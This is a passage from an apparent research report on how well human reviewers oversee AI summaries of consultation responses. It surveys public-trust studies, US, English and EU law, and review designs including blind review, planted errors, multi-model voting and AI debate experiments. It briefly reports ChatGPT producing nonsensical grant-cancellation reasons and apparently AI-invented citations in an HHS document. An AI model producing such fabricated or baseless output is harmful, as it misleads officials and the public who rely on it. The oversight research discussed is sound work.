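| I am comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 24% | 34% |

Even in a random sample of this size, the 42% would have a margin of error of about eight points. When participants could choose up to three of six safeguards, 85% chose human oversight, and more than half chose clear records.

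Participants in Nesta's study may not have had in mind the kind of oversight Consult gets. As an example of oversight, Nesta suggested that an analyst could assign themes to a sample of responses and compare them with the tool's, which sounds close to blind review. In the large evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, reviewers instead edited theme assignments that Consult had already made. One participant in Nesta's study liked "the constant checking of it", but the government was already planning to use Consult without having officials review every response.

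Nesta took some care over balance. An independent expert assessed Consult using information from its developer, and an AI expert, Nesta's own staff and the developer all checked the video scripts. But participants could not have learned from the scripts how often Consult's reviewers miss its errors, because nobody had measured it. Nesta also says that Consult would need a new assessment if people stopped approving its themes, but its examples of changes that would require one do not include ending checks on individual responses.

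The Department for Transport had asked similar questions two years earlier, before CAT existed. Its *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023) reports on three workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. Researchers also interviewed ten people who had recently responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine representatives of transport organisations. The study was qualitative and does not give the percentage of people who supported the plan.

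Most participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, more so than with AI drafting letters. Many were comfortable only if humans were involved, both to check the quality and because they thought a machine could not be accountable for its output. One said, "Humans will still be in charge of the outcomes, so it feels safe." Others predicted that civil servants would become overconfident in the AI and check its work carelessly, or lose the skills they needed to check it at all. A few replied that careless checking probably happened already.

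The Department for Transport (DfT) told participants that the proposal they were judging was "at a very early stage". It also told them that a human would stay in the loop, which reassured them that someone would find and fix any mistakes. In CAT's eventual design, however, checking the theme mapping is optional, and DfT says in its evaluation that the design "accepts some degree of error" at that stage. DfT still cites the 2023 study as evidence that the public likes the way CAT divides the work. The study does support keeping people involved, but the participants had not agreed to leave mapping errors uncorrected.

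The researchers also tested three labels for letters that AI had helped to write. Participants strongly preferred the label with the strongest claim of human review, which ended "It has been fully checked by a human". An institution that used such a label on a consultation report would gain trust even if reviewers had checked only a small sample.

Neither study can show that human review increases trust, because neither compared people who expected it with people who didn't. The share of Nesta's participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% over the session, but this could reflect anything they saw or discussed. In a better test, researchers would tell one random group that a person checks every response, another that a person checks 200 per question, and a third that nobody checks. If the first two groups trusted the process equally, institutions could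 gain as much trust from a small check as from a full one, and would have little reason to pay for the full one.

### Letting people check their own summaries

Some systems let people outside the institution check how a machine has read a text. The parties can do this in the American Arbitration Association's system, and the teacher in Lowell did it with the Massachusetts essays. In both cases, the person checking knows the text well and has a reason to care about a mistake.

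In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should be traceable to the evidence and open to challenge by the people they represent. The published descriptions of Consult and CAT include no step for respondents to make such a challenge. In the 2023 interviews, some organisations that respond to consultations feared that AI would disregard an important point if only one respondent made it. "The hope is that somebody will think about it," one told the researchers for DfT.

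A council could email each respondent the stance and themes it had recorded and ask whether anything was missing. The pharmacist would see theme A but not theme C, and would know at once that the council had lost the point about August.

The workload would be manageable. If 4,000 of 5,000 respondents left an email address, one in ten of them objected, and an official spent three minutes on each objection, the work would take 20 hours. A reviewer would need about 26 hours to check all 5,000 responses at 19 seconds each. The official would look only at cases where the person who wrote the response thought the record of it was wrong.

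One drawback is that confident people with time to spare would object more often than others, so the corrections would favour them. Campaigns could organise objections in bulk, and some people would use the email to argue about the road again. The official would also need permission to add a theme after sign-off, or they could not act on the pharmacist's correction.

Publishing the responses lets anyone search them for arguments that the official summary left out, even if nobody recorded the reviewers' decisions. US agencies post most comments on proposed rules online, so researchers such as Fan and Yao could analyse them independently. Publication would suit a consultation about a shopping street better than one about disability benefits, where people describe their health and finances and may be identifiable even without their names.

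## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

Courts do not expect a minister to read 50,000 consultation responses. Officials have long read, sorted and summarised material for decision-makers, and the law allows this provided that the important arguments reach the person deciding. It is less settled whether software may do this work in place of officials.

### The American duties to consider and to answer

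The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, governs how US federal agencies make most rules. An agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and, "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. Courts have also required agencies to answer significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if, assuming it is true, it would bear on the decision and could require a change to the rule. One letter that points out a fault in the agency's data therefore needs a proper answer, even though a single sentence might be enough to answer a thousand letters that say only "drop this rule".

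A court can set aside a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem (Ascher and Lewis, *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*). Failing to answer a single objection can be enough. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to cut air pollution across many states because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to address whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. Four of the nine justices dissented, partly because they thought no commenter had raised the point clearly. A model that sorts comments may therefore have to recognise objections even when judges would disagree about whether anyone had raised them.

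Anyone can check whether an agency answered a comment, because the agency publishes its answers with the rule, but it is much harder to check whether anybody considered the comment.

### "The one who decides must hear"

The leading case on consideration concerns a 1933 order in which the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling animals. The agents brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had signed the order without reading the evidence or their briefs and knew only what staff had told him. An Acting Secretary had heard their arguments but did not make the decision.

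In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that market agents could try to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence, and were entitled to have the order set aside if they succeeded. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," though hearing could include reading. An examiner could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, but the officer who made the findings still had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified them.

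The order claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". The Court refused to treat that claim as conclusive, because doing so would let an official satisfy the law "by mere assertion". An agency that prints "a human reviewed all comments" in its final rule makes the same kind of claim.

*Morgan* is limited because it interpreted a statute requiring a "full hearing", which the APA does not require for ordinary rules. It also proved difficult to enforce. The government had warned that letting challengers question officials about how carefully they had read the record would paralyse agencies, and the Court later accepted much of this view. When the Secretary eventually testified, he said he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift, and in 1938 the Court declined to look further into his thinking. In 1941 it said that nobody should have questioned him about it at all. Challengers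 now need strong evidence of bad faith before a court will allow such questions.

For ordinary rules, the closest equivalent is a 1984 warning from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis admit that the limits of this principle are far from clear.

### A rare objection under a general theme

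Suppose an agency proposes an emissions limit for factory boilers and receives 8,000 comments. One engineer writes that the agency tested its filters only on boilers running at full power, and that the filters fail at half power, which is how most boilers run. A model groups this comment with 900 complaints about expense under "cost and feasibility" and summarizes them all as complaints that the filters are expensive and impractical. A staff member checks the summary against the ten comments it quotes, finds it accurate and drafts a reply about expense. A senior official reads the summary and the reply and signs the rule.

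The rule is open to legal challenge whether a subordinate or a model misfiled the engineer's letter. The engineer's point would undermine the limit if it were true, so the agency had to answer it, and a reply about expense doesn't do that. The engineer's employer can sue and show the court the letter and the missing answer. The judge wouldn't need to know that a model was involved. The duty to answer therefore allows the agency to use software in place of a subordinate, but the agency carries the same risk for the software's mistakes.

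The duty to consider is harder to apply. The official did appraise the evidence as it arrived, and *Morgan* allowed others to sift it. But if a junior lawyer had misfiled the letter, somebody at the agency would have read it and might have remembered it when the filters came up in a meeting. Because the model misfiled it, nobody at the agency has ever known about the problem. Whether this matters legally depends on whether "competent subordinates" must be people, which the justices had no reason to ask in 1936. The D.C. Circuit's warning might not help either, because a court could see one misfiled letter in 8,000 as an ordinary slip rather than a severe skew.

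The staff member in this example did what institutions usually ask of a human in the loop, and it made no difference. To address this problem, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) recommends that agencies treat a model like a junior employee and not use it where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking a claim that the rule is consistent with all of them is much harder because the lawyer would have to look for decisions the model missed.

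A summary of 8,000 comments resembles the second claim. Ascher suggests testing a model on old rules, where its output can be compared with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summaries against comments that staff independently consider significant. The first test would show how often the model obscures objections like the engineer's. The second would reveal that it had obscured this letter only if someone on the staff had already found the letter.

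### Does the law care how the agency got there?

In 2026, lawyers debated these questions in a series on a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog. They disagreed most about whether courts should look at the process behind a rule or only at the rule and its published reasons.

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to focus on the rule itself. If the agency supports the rule with evidence, responds to significant comments and explains its reasoning coherently, a judge probably won't ask how it used AI unless something outside the rule raises suspicion. If the agency ignores a major concern, a court will strike the rule down whether or not the agency used AI. They point out that agencies already hire contractors to summarise comments, and that commenters often write mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. But they think a judge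 who already doubts an agency's reasons may doubt them more after learning that a model helped to write them.

Ascher and Lewis argue that the APA can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement. An agency that relies on a mathematical model must explain its assumptions and defend its method, so they think an agency that relies on a language model should have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model. They also doubt that approving a model's analysis unread counts as "consideration". They mainly criticize a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment. At that pace, a reviewer would finish 100,000 comments in under 17 minutes, which is too fast to read any of them. Ascher and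 Lewis accept that real human review, which EPA says it requires, would change their analysis.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida shows how an agency might comply on paper. In her example, a housing agency has AI analyse the comments and draft every reply, and a person approves each draft. The public receives fuller answers than usual, yet perhaps nobody has read even the best comments in full. The agency could also tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give an employee the same instruction, but the employee may start to have doubts while writing.

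A prompt is written down, while a manager's hint in a corridor usually isn't. Such a prompt would be unusually good evidence that the agency had made up its mind, if a court ever saw it. But prompts are hard to obtain, which is why Aida wants agencies to disclose their use of AI and perhaps their prompts.

Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the closing essay in the series, describes other contributors who went further in each direction. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, argues that AI-drafted justifications for rules can't be lawful because the reasoning has to be human, and calls a mere human in the loop "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". Cary Coglianese thinks AI will matter legally mainly where it makes an agency's work worse. Adam Crews warns that today's judges may ask where the statute mentions any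 of these duties. If a lawsuit used a 1973 precedent on disclosing technical data to force an agency to reveal its use of AI, the court might overturn the precedent.

Outside the series, Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* sets out the position of the advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes agencies using AI at any stage of rulemaking. A bill in Congress, H.R. 67, would instead add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

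Jones and Ünel are probably right about what most courts will do. Judges review a written record and, since the later *Morgan* decisions, have been reluctant to ask officials how they reached their conclusions. A reviewer's careful reading will therefore rarely save a rule in court, unless it produces an answer that would otherwise be missing. Ascher and Lewis could still be right about the statute, since an agency can breach a duty that nobody can enforce.

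### Rulings and guidance so far

No court appears to have decided whether an agency has "considered" comments that only a model read. Two rulings on grants address a closely related issue.

One case concerns the humanities grants that DOGE staff screened with ChatGPT in 2025. According to Judge McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chair, received a list of grants with a short reason for cancelling each one. He did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He wrote to DOGE that projects should continue if the stated reason showed no link to diversity programmes, but added in the same email, "it's your decision". The two DOGE staff members rejected his recommendation.

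When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the reasons, he agreed that they made no sense. ChatGPT had linked a plan to digitise a medical library's flap books to diversity because the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald could recognise ChatGPT's errors but had no power to correct them, although Congress had given him, as chair, authority over the grants.

McMahon ruled that cancelling more than 1,400 grants violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel them. The ruling did not rest on the APA's ban on arbitrary action, so it settles little about comments. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case.

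The other ruling concerns new conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services set for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. A federal judge put the conditions on hold and called them "likely arbitrary and capricious", according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Of seven articles the department cited, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. The judge called such references a hallmark of AI-generated citations. This fits Jones and Ünel's prediction, because the faults were visible in the document and the judge could act on them without finding out who or what had written it.

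Evidence about how agencies read comments may have to come from public records lawsuits. Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, asked the Department of Education in July 2025 whether it uses AI to analyse comments, and sued after getting no response. Democracy Forward, another legal group, is suing four agencies for documents on the use of AI to remove regulations.

Federal guidance doesn't fill the gap. Agencies must test and assess "high-impact" AI before they use it, but AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, but an agency can keep a comment tool out of the category by treating its summaries as one input among many, much as EPA did with its pilot for drafting replies.

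*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to give staff a way to report outputs that violate its principles. The principles come from an executive order that calls for "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" AI. A model that files the engineer's letter under "cost and feasibility" hasn't obviously violated either principle.

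### Conscientious consideration in England

The English duty comes mainly from judges. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent LBC, ex parte Gunning*, the High Court adopted four rules now known as the Gunning principles:

- The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
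- It must allow enough time.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

The Supreme Court approved the principles in *Moseley* (2014). Haringey council lost because it had consulted residents on cutting help with council tax without telling them about other ways to make up the money. This failure came before residents replied, so the case gives little guidance on how a council should read the replies.

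A minister can conscientiously consider consultation responses without reading them personally. In the National Association of Health Stores' 2005 challenge to a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may analyse and summarise material for ministers. But it rejected the idea that a minister automatically knows whatever the department knows. If a fact is so important that the law obliges the minister to weigh it, someone has to tell the minister.

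The same reasoning would apply to the councillors who vote on Station Road. If their two-page summary leaves out the August traffic count, they have not considered it, even if an official read the pharmacist's response carefully. Whether the decision is unlawful would then depend on how much the survey mattered. The omission would be hard to defend if the survey were the council's main reason for the closure, but much easier to defend if the council relied on air quality. A court must also normally refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the omission.

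One response can decide a case. In 2018 the High Court held that the Mayor of London's policing office acted unlawfully when it decided to close Wimbledon police station, because it had not conscientiously considered a point made by a local resident, Paul Kohler. But English law, unlike American law, imposes no general duty to publish an answer to every significant point. If the council's report doesn't mention August, the pharmacist can't tell whether the councillors considered the point and rejected it or never saw it.

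### Article 14 and the uses it covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

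The requirement that reviewers have authority is useful because it rules out reviewers in the position of the humanities endowment's chair. The provision on automation bias is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, with some exceptions for minor or preparatory tasks:

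| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring essays | Yes, as a system that evaluates learning outcomes |
| Helping an arbitrator to assess facts and apply the law | Yes, if the result has legal effects for the parties |
| Sorting or summarising consultation responses | Not listed |
| Reviewing papers for a journal | Not listed |

The exceptions could matter for examiners, because the Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. The averaging system for GRE essays probably would not qualify for an exception, since the machine's score counts towards the result.

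These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An examination body in the EU has no duty to comply with Article 14 until 2 December 2027.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

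In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how far an organisation can avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve each result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

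Suppose an examination body buys essay scores from a contractor, and the body's staff approve 99 in 100 of them. By the Court's reasoning, the contractor's score might be the real decision for a candidate who fails. The Polish job centres would have faced a similar argument, because their clerks overruled the system in under 1% of cases. However, SCHUFA and its clients were separate organisations, and how the ruling applies is less certain when the machine and the reviewer belong to the same organisation.

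Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a formal signature isn't enough.

Neither version is likely to help the pharmacist, because leaving theme C unticked is not a decision about them and has no legal effect on them, even if the closure later hurts the pharmacy.

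### What each regime asks for

| | A person present | A person able to change the result | Proof that arguments were considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rulemaking (APA) | Disputed | An accountable agency, but no named reviewer | Yes, as published answers to significant comments |
| English consultation law | Yes, the decision-maker | Yes, while the proposal is still open to change | Only if someone challenges the decision |
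| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk uses | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Yes, and the person affected can often contest the result | No |

European law therefore regulates the reviewer most closely in essay scoring and arbitration, where one person's result is at stake. American and English law cover the arguments in a consultation most fully, but largely leave the reviewer's time, training and powers to the institution. A council could comply fully with Article 14 and still miss the point about August, because a reviewer with full power to override the machine can use that power only if they know there is something to override.

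The American duty to answer objections is the most helpful to someone in the pharmacist's position, because whoever raised an objection can see that it wasn't answered. But enforcing the duty requires a lawsuit, which a pharmacist probably can't afford, though the boiler engineer's employer probably can.

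## Which designs keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

The law mostly lets institutions decide what a reviewer sees and when. The council could show its reviewer the pharmacist's response with theme A already ticked, or with every box empty. It could also delay showing the ticks for 30 seconds, include some deliberately wrong ones, or use two models to generate opposing arguments about the August traffic count. Researchers have tested versions of most of these designs, though rarely on people reading consultation responses.

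### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This may also reduce fear of blame, because reviewers aren't overruling anything when they judge first.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether three defendants were guilty. A supposed AI assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. People judged the third less accurately when they saw the AI's assessment before giving their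 own view than when they gave their view first. Part of that result was unavoidable, since a suggestion can't influence a judgement already given.

A better test compares people's answers after everyone has seen the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran this kind of test with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise. Another saw the recommendation before choosing and could also revise. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error, such as treating a quiet pupil as disengaged although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

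When the advice was misleading, participants who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct final answer and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice in full. When the advice was good, their odds of a correct answer were 18% lower. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may make correct answers less likely when the advice is good.

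The drawback would matter more with an accurate tool, because reviewers would have fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to wrongly override. An institution with a good tool therefore has less reason to make reviewers judge every item before seeing the tool's output, but it still needs such blind judgements on a random sample to measure the tool's accuracy.

Blind judgement may not take much longer than editing an AI's suggestions. Crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 54 seconds labelling a passage of about 100 words without help, and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. But the policy experts studied by Choi and colleagues read faster with suggestions, so an institution should time its own reviewers before assuming either result.

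### How many responses to read blind

A reviewer who reads *n* randomly chosen responses will meet a theme present in a share *q* of them with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

For a theme in 2% of responses, reading 150 gives 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

CAT's calculator addresses the harder question of whether every theme will turn up. In the example from the Department for Transport, with 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses, it recommends 120 responses. The short formula gives almost the same answer, 112 responses, which is the number needed to keep the chance of missing at least one of the 15 themes, at most 15 × (1 − *q*)^*n*, below 5%.

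Both answers depend heavily on the minimum frequency a theme needs to count. The department set this at 5%, based on a research company's rule of thumb, and acknowledges that the results are sensitive to it.

| Share of responses containing each theme | Responses to read for a 95% chance of meeting one such theme | Responses to read for a 95% chance of meeting all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 112 |
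| 2% | 149 | 283 |
| 1% | 299 | 568 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,701 |

The size of the consultation hardly matters. A sample of 300 is about as informative about 50,000 responses as it is about 5,000.

A reviewer can read a response and miss a theme in it. If a theme appears in 2% of responses and the reviewer recognises it only seven times in ten, the chance of finding it in 150 responses falls from 95% to 88%. A reviewer who sees a point only once also can't tell whether a thousand people made it or just one. The chance of a 2% theme appearing at least twice in 150 responses is about 80%.

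CAT's reviewers can see the machine's list of themes while they read, which may lead them to fit responses into those themes. Reviewers who write their own list from the sample before opening the machine's avoid this problem, but they probably need more time than CAT's reviewers, who reported an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion. It is meant to counter both anchoring and the tendency to accept an answer to save effort. Buçinca and colleagues compared three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI that was right three times in four made suggestions and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others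 first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI misled them, and they made almost no difference overall. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% with a forcing step. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three steps, so a 30-second wait may help as much as deciding first. But only deciding first gives the institution a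 record of what the reviewer thought.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed especially among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had more success by asking reviewers a specific question. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether its draft was ready. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would change if one step were different, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both brought no further benefit.

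A policy team could also ask what assumptions a list of themes is based on. The Station Road list might be based on the assumption that people are commenting on the closure and not on the council's evidence. A reviewer who noticed this would have a reason to add theme C.

Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which step to use. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought the less effective question was more helpful. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. So the fact that CAT's users found its theme review easy is weak evidence about how many missing themes they would notice.

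### Planted errors

An institution that plants errors in its reviewers' queue should start with responses that two people have assessed blind and agreed on, so that it knows which ticks are correct. The proportion of planted errors that reviewers catch reflects the combined effect of every cause of deference, but doesn't show which cause is responsible.

The items have to include a wrong machine answer. Schroeder and colleagues used check questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. Workers passed them about as often with suggestions as without, even though the suggestions changed their other labels. Easy questions can identify inattentive people but miss attentive people who defer to the machine.

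Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a department removes 100 correct ticks and its reviewers restore 60. If they also add 300 ticks that the machine had missed, the machine probably missed about 300 / 0.6 = 500 in total, and about 200 are still missing. With only 100 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 50 to 70%, so the number still missing could be from about 130 to 300. It could be higher if real omissions are harder to notice than planted ones, as they often will be, because a model is more likely to miss a point that the respondent only implies.

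The department also has to score how often reviewers change correct marks. Otherwise, reviewers can pass the test most safely by changing every mark that looks doubtful. The department should tell reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, which is fairer and may keep them alert. It should remove those errors before counting themes.

Planted errors should be about as common as the machine's real ones. Half of the recommendations in Yan's study were misleading, and people who see that many errors may become more suspicious than a reviewer who sees one in 50.

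### Sending people the doubtful cases

Because reviewers have limited attention, routing tries to send them the outputs most likely to be wrong. In CAT, the model's token probabilities were close to 1 even for marks that reviewers judged wrong, so a model's own confidence, though convenient, may not be a reliable way to choose those outputs.

Disagreement between models may work better if the models make different mistakes. If three models vote on each mark and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, they will split on about 14% of marks, and those marks will include 98% of the majority's errors. A reviewer who settled only the split votes could remove nearly every error.

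Now suppose all three also misread the same 5% of responses. These errors are unanimous, so none reaches the reviewer, and the split votes contain only about 12% of all errors. The institution can't tell from the votes which situation it is in, so it also has to check a random sample of unanimous marks.

A reviewer's confidence can also be a useful signal of accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their confidence after reading arguments for two competing claims. These judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A department could send a second reviewer the items on which the first was unsure. It should record the first reviewer's confidence before showing the machine's answer, because the suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder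 and colleagues made workers more confident.

### Explanations, passages and alternative readings

An explanation is supposed to let a reviewer judge whether the AI's suggestion is well founded. In the meal experiment, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion with an explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time, while people with no AI found it 49% of the time.

The experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when the machine's answer is easy to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, which may explain the difference.

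This favours showing the reviewer the passage behind each tick rather than a paragraph of reasons, because a reviewer can compare a quotation with a theme in seconds. Quotations don't reveal missing ticks, but software could also highlight the sentences that no theme accounts for. In the pharmacist's response, it would highlight the sentence about August. The design needs testing, because the highlighting depends on the same model that missed theme C, and a reviewer might stop reading the text that isn't highlighted.

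Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternative ideas might also reduce the influence of a single answer, though they did not test this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with 192 people, who answered difficult two-choice questions and could consult an older model, GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers.

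The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who consulted it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time. The 73% is not significantly different from the model's own score, so seeing both arguments may have kept people from doing worse than the model, but it did not help them do better.

Milder changes in presentation may reduce deference without improving judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or without stating the answer directly. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally no better at deciding when to rely on it. Such changes are little help to a department whose reviewers already reject good suggestions.

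### Two models arguing before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This design mainly addresses the judge's tendency to defer to a model that seems competent or explains its answer fluently, because both models seem equally able and the judge hears a fluent case against each answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, either after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or after questioning a single copy that argued for one side. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0% with the single copy. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions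 with the single copy and 8.6% of sessions with debate.

Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models in five experiments with 507 participants, on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than guessing, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. Weaker AI models did not consistently benefit from debate when they acted as judges, so a council can't assume that a cheap model could take the reviewer's place.

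Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of these combined judgements rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. Users of CAT often want to discuss a theme with a colleague, and this result suggests both should write down their views first.

Both experiments compared debate with an unusually bad adviser, a single model that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A real tool gives the answer it rates most likely, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model that advised this way. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because their adviser also argued for assigned positions.

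Judges who already trust the model are another problem. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answers and knew that these were usually, but not always, right. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

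After doing their research, people were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A reviewer who sees theme C unticked, looks for a reason to object and finds none could be falsely reassured in the same way.

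Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, but their result is a reason to hide the machine's verdict from anyone judging one. The evidence still comes from questions with known answers, but whether the August count deserves a reply is partly a matter of policy. No experiment described here shows that debate improves that kind of decision.

Debate is also slow. Sessions in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, so debating each of 50,000 responses would take more than 9,000 hours. A department could hold debates on a few dozen disputed points.

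### A consultation of 50,000 responses

Suppose a department asks one open question and receives 50,000 responses of about 40 words each. It expects around 15 main themes and uses three models that vote on every mark. The best-supported measures are having reviewers read blind and decide before they see the models' marks, with planted errors to check whether this works. The plan below also sends reviewers the responses on which the models' votes split. This measure has less evidence behind it, but it is included because it shows reviewers where to look.

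| Step | Amount of work | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
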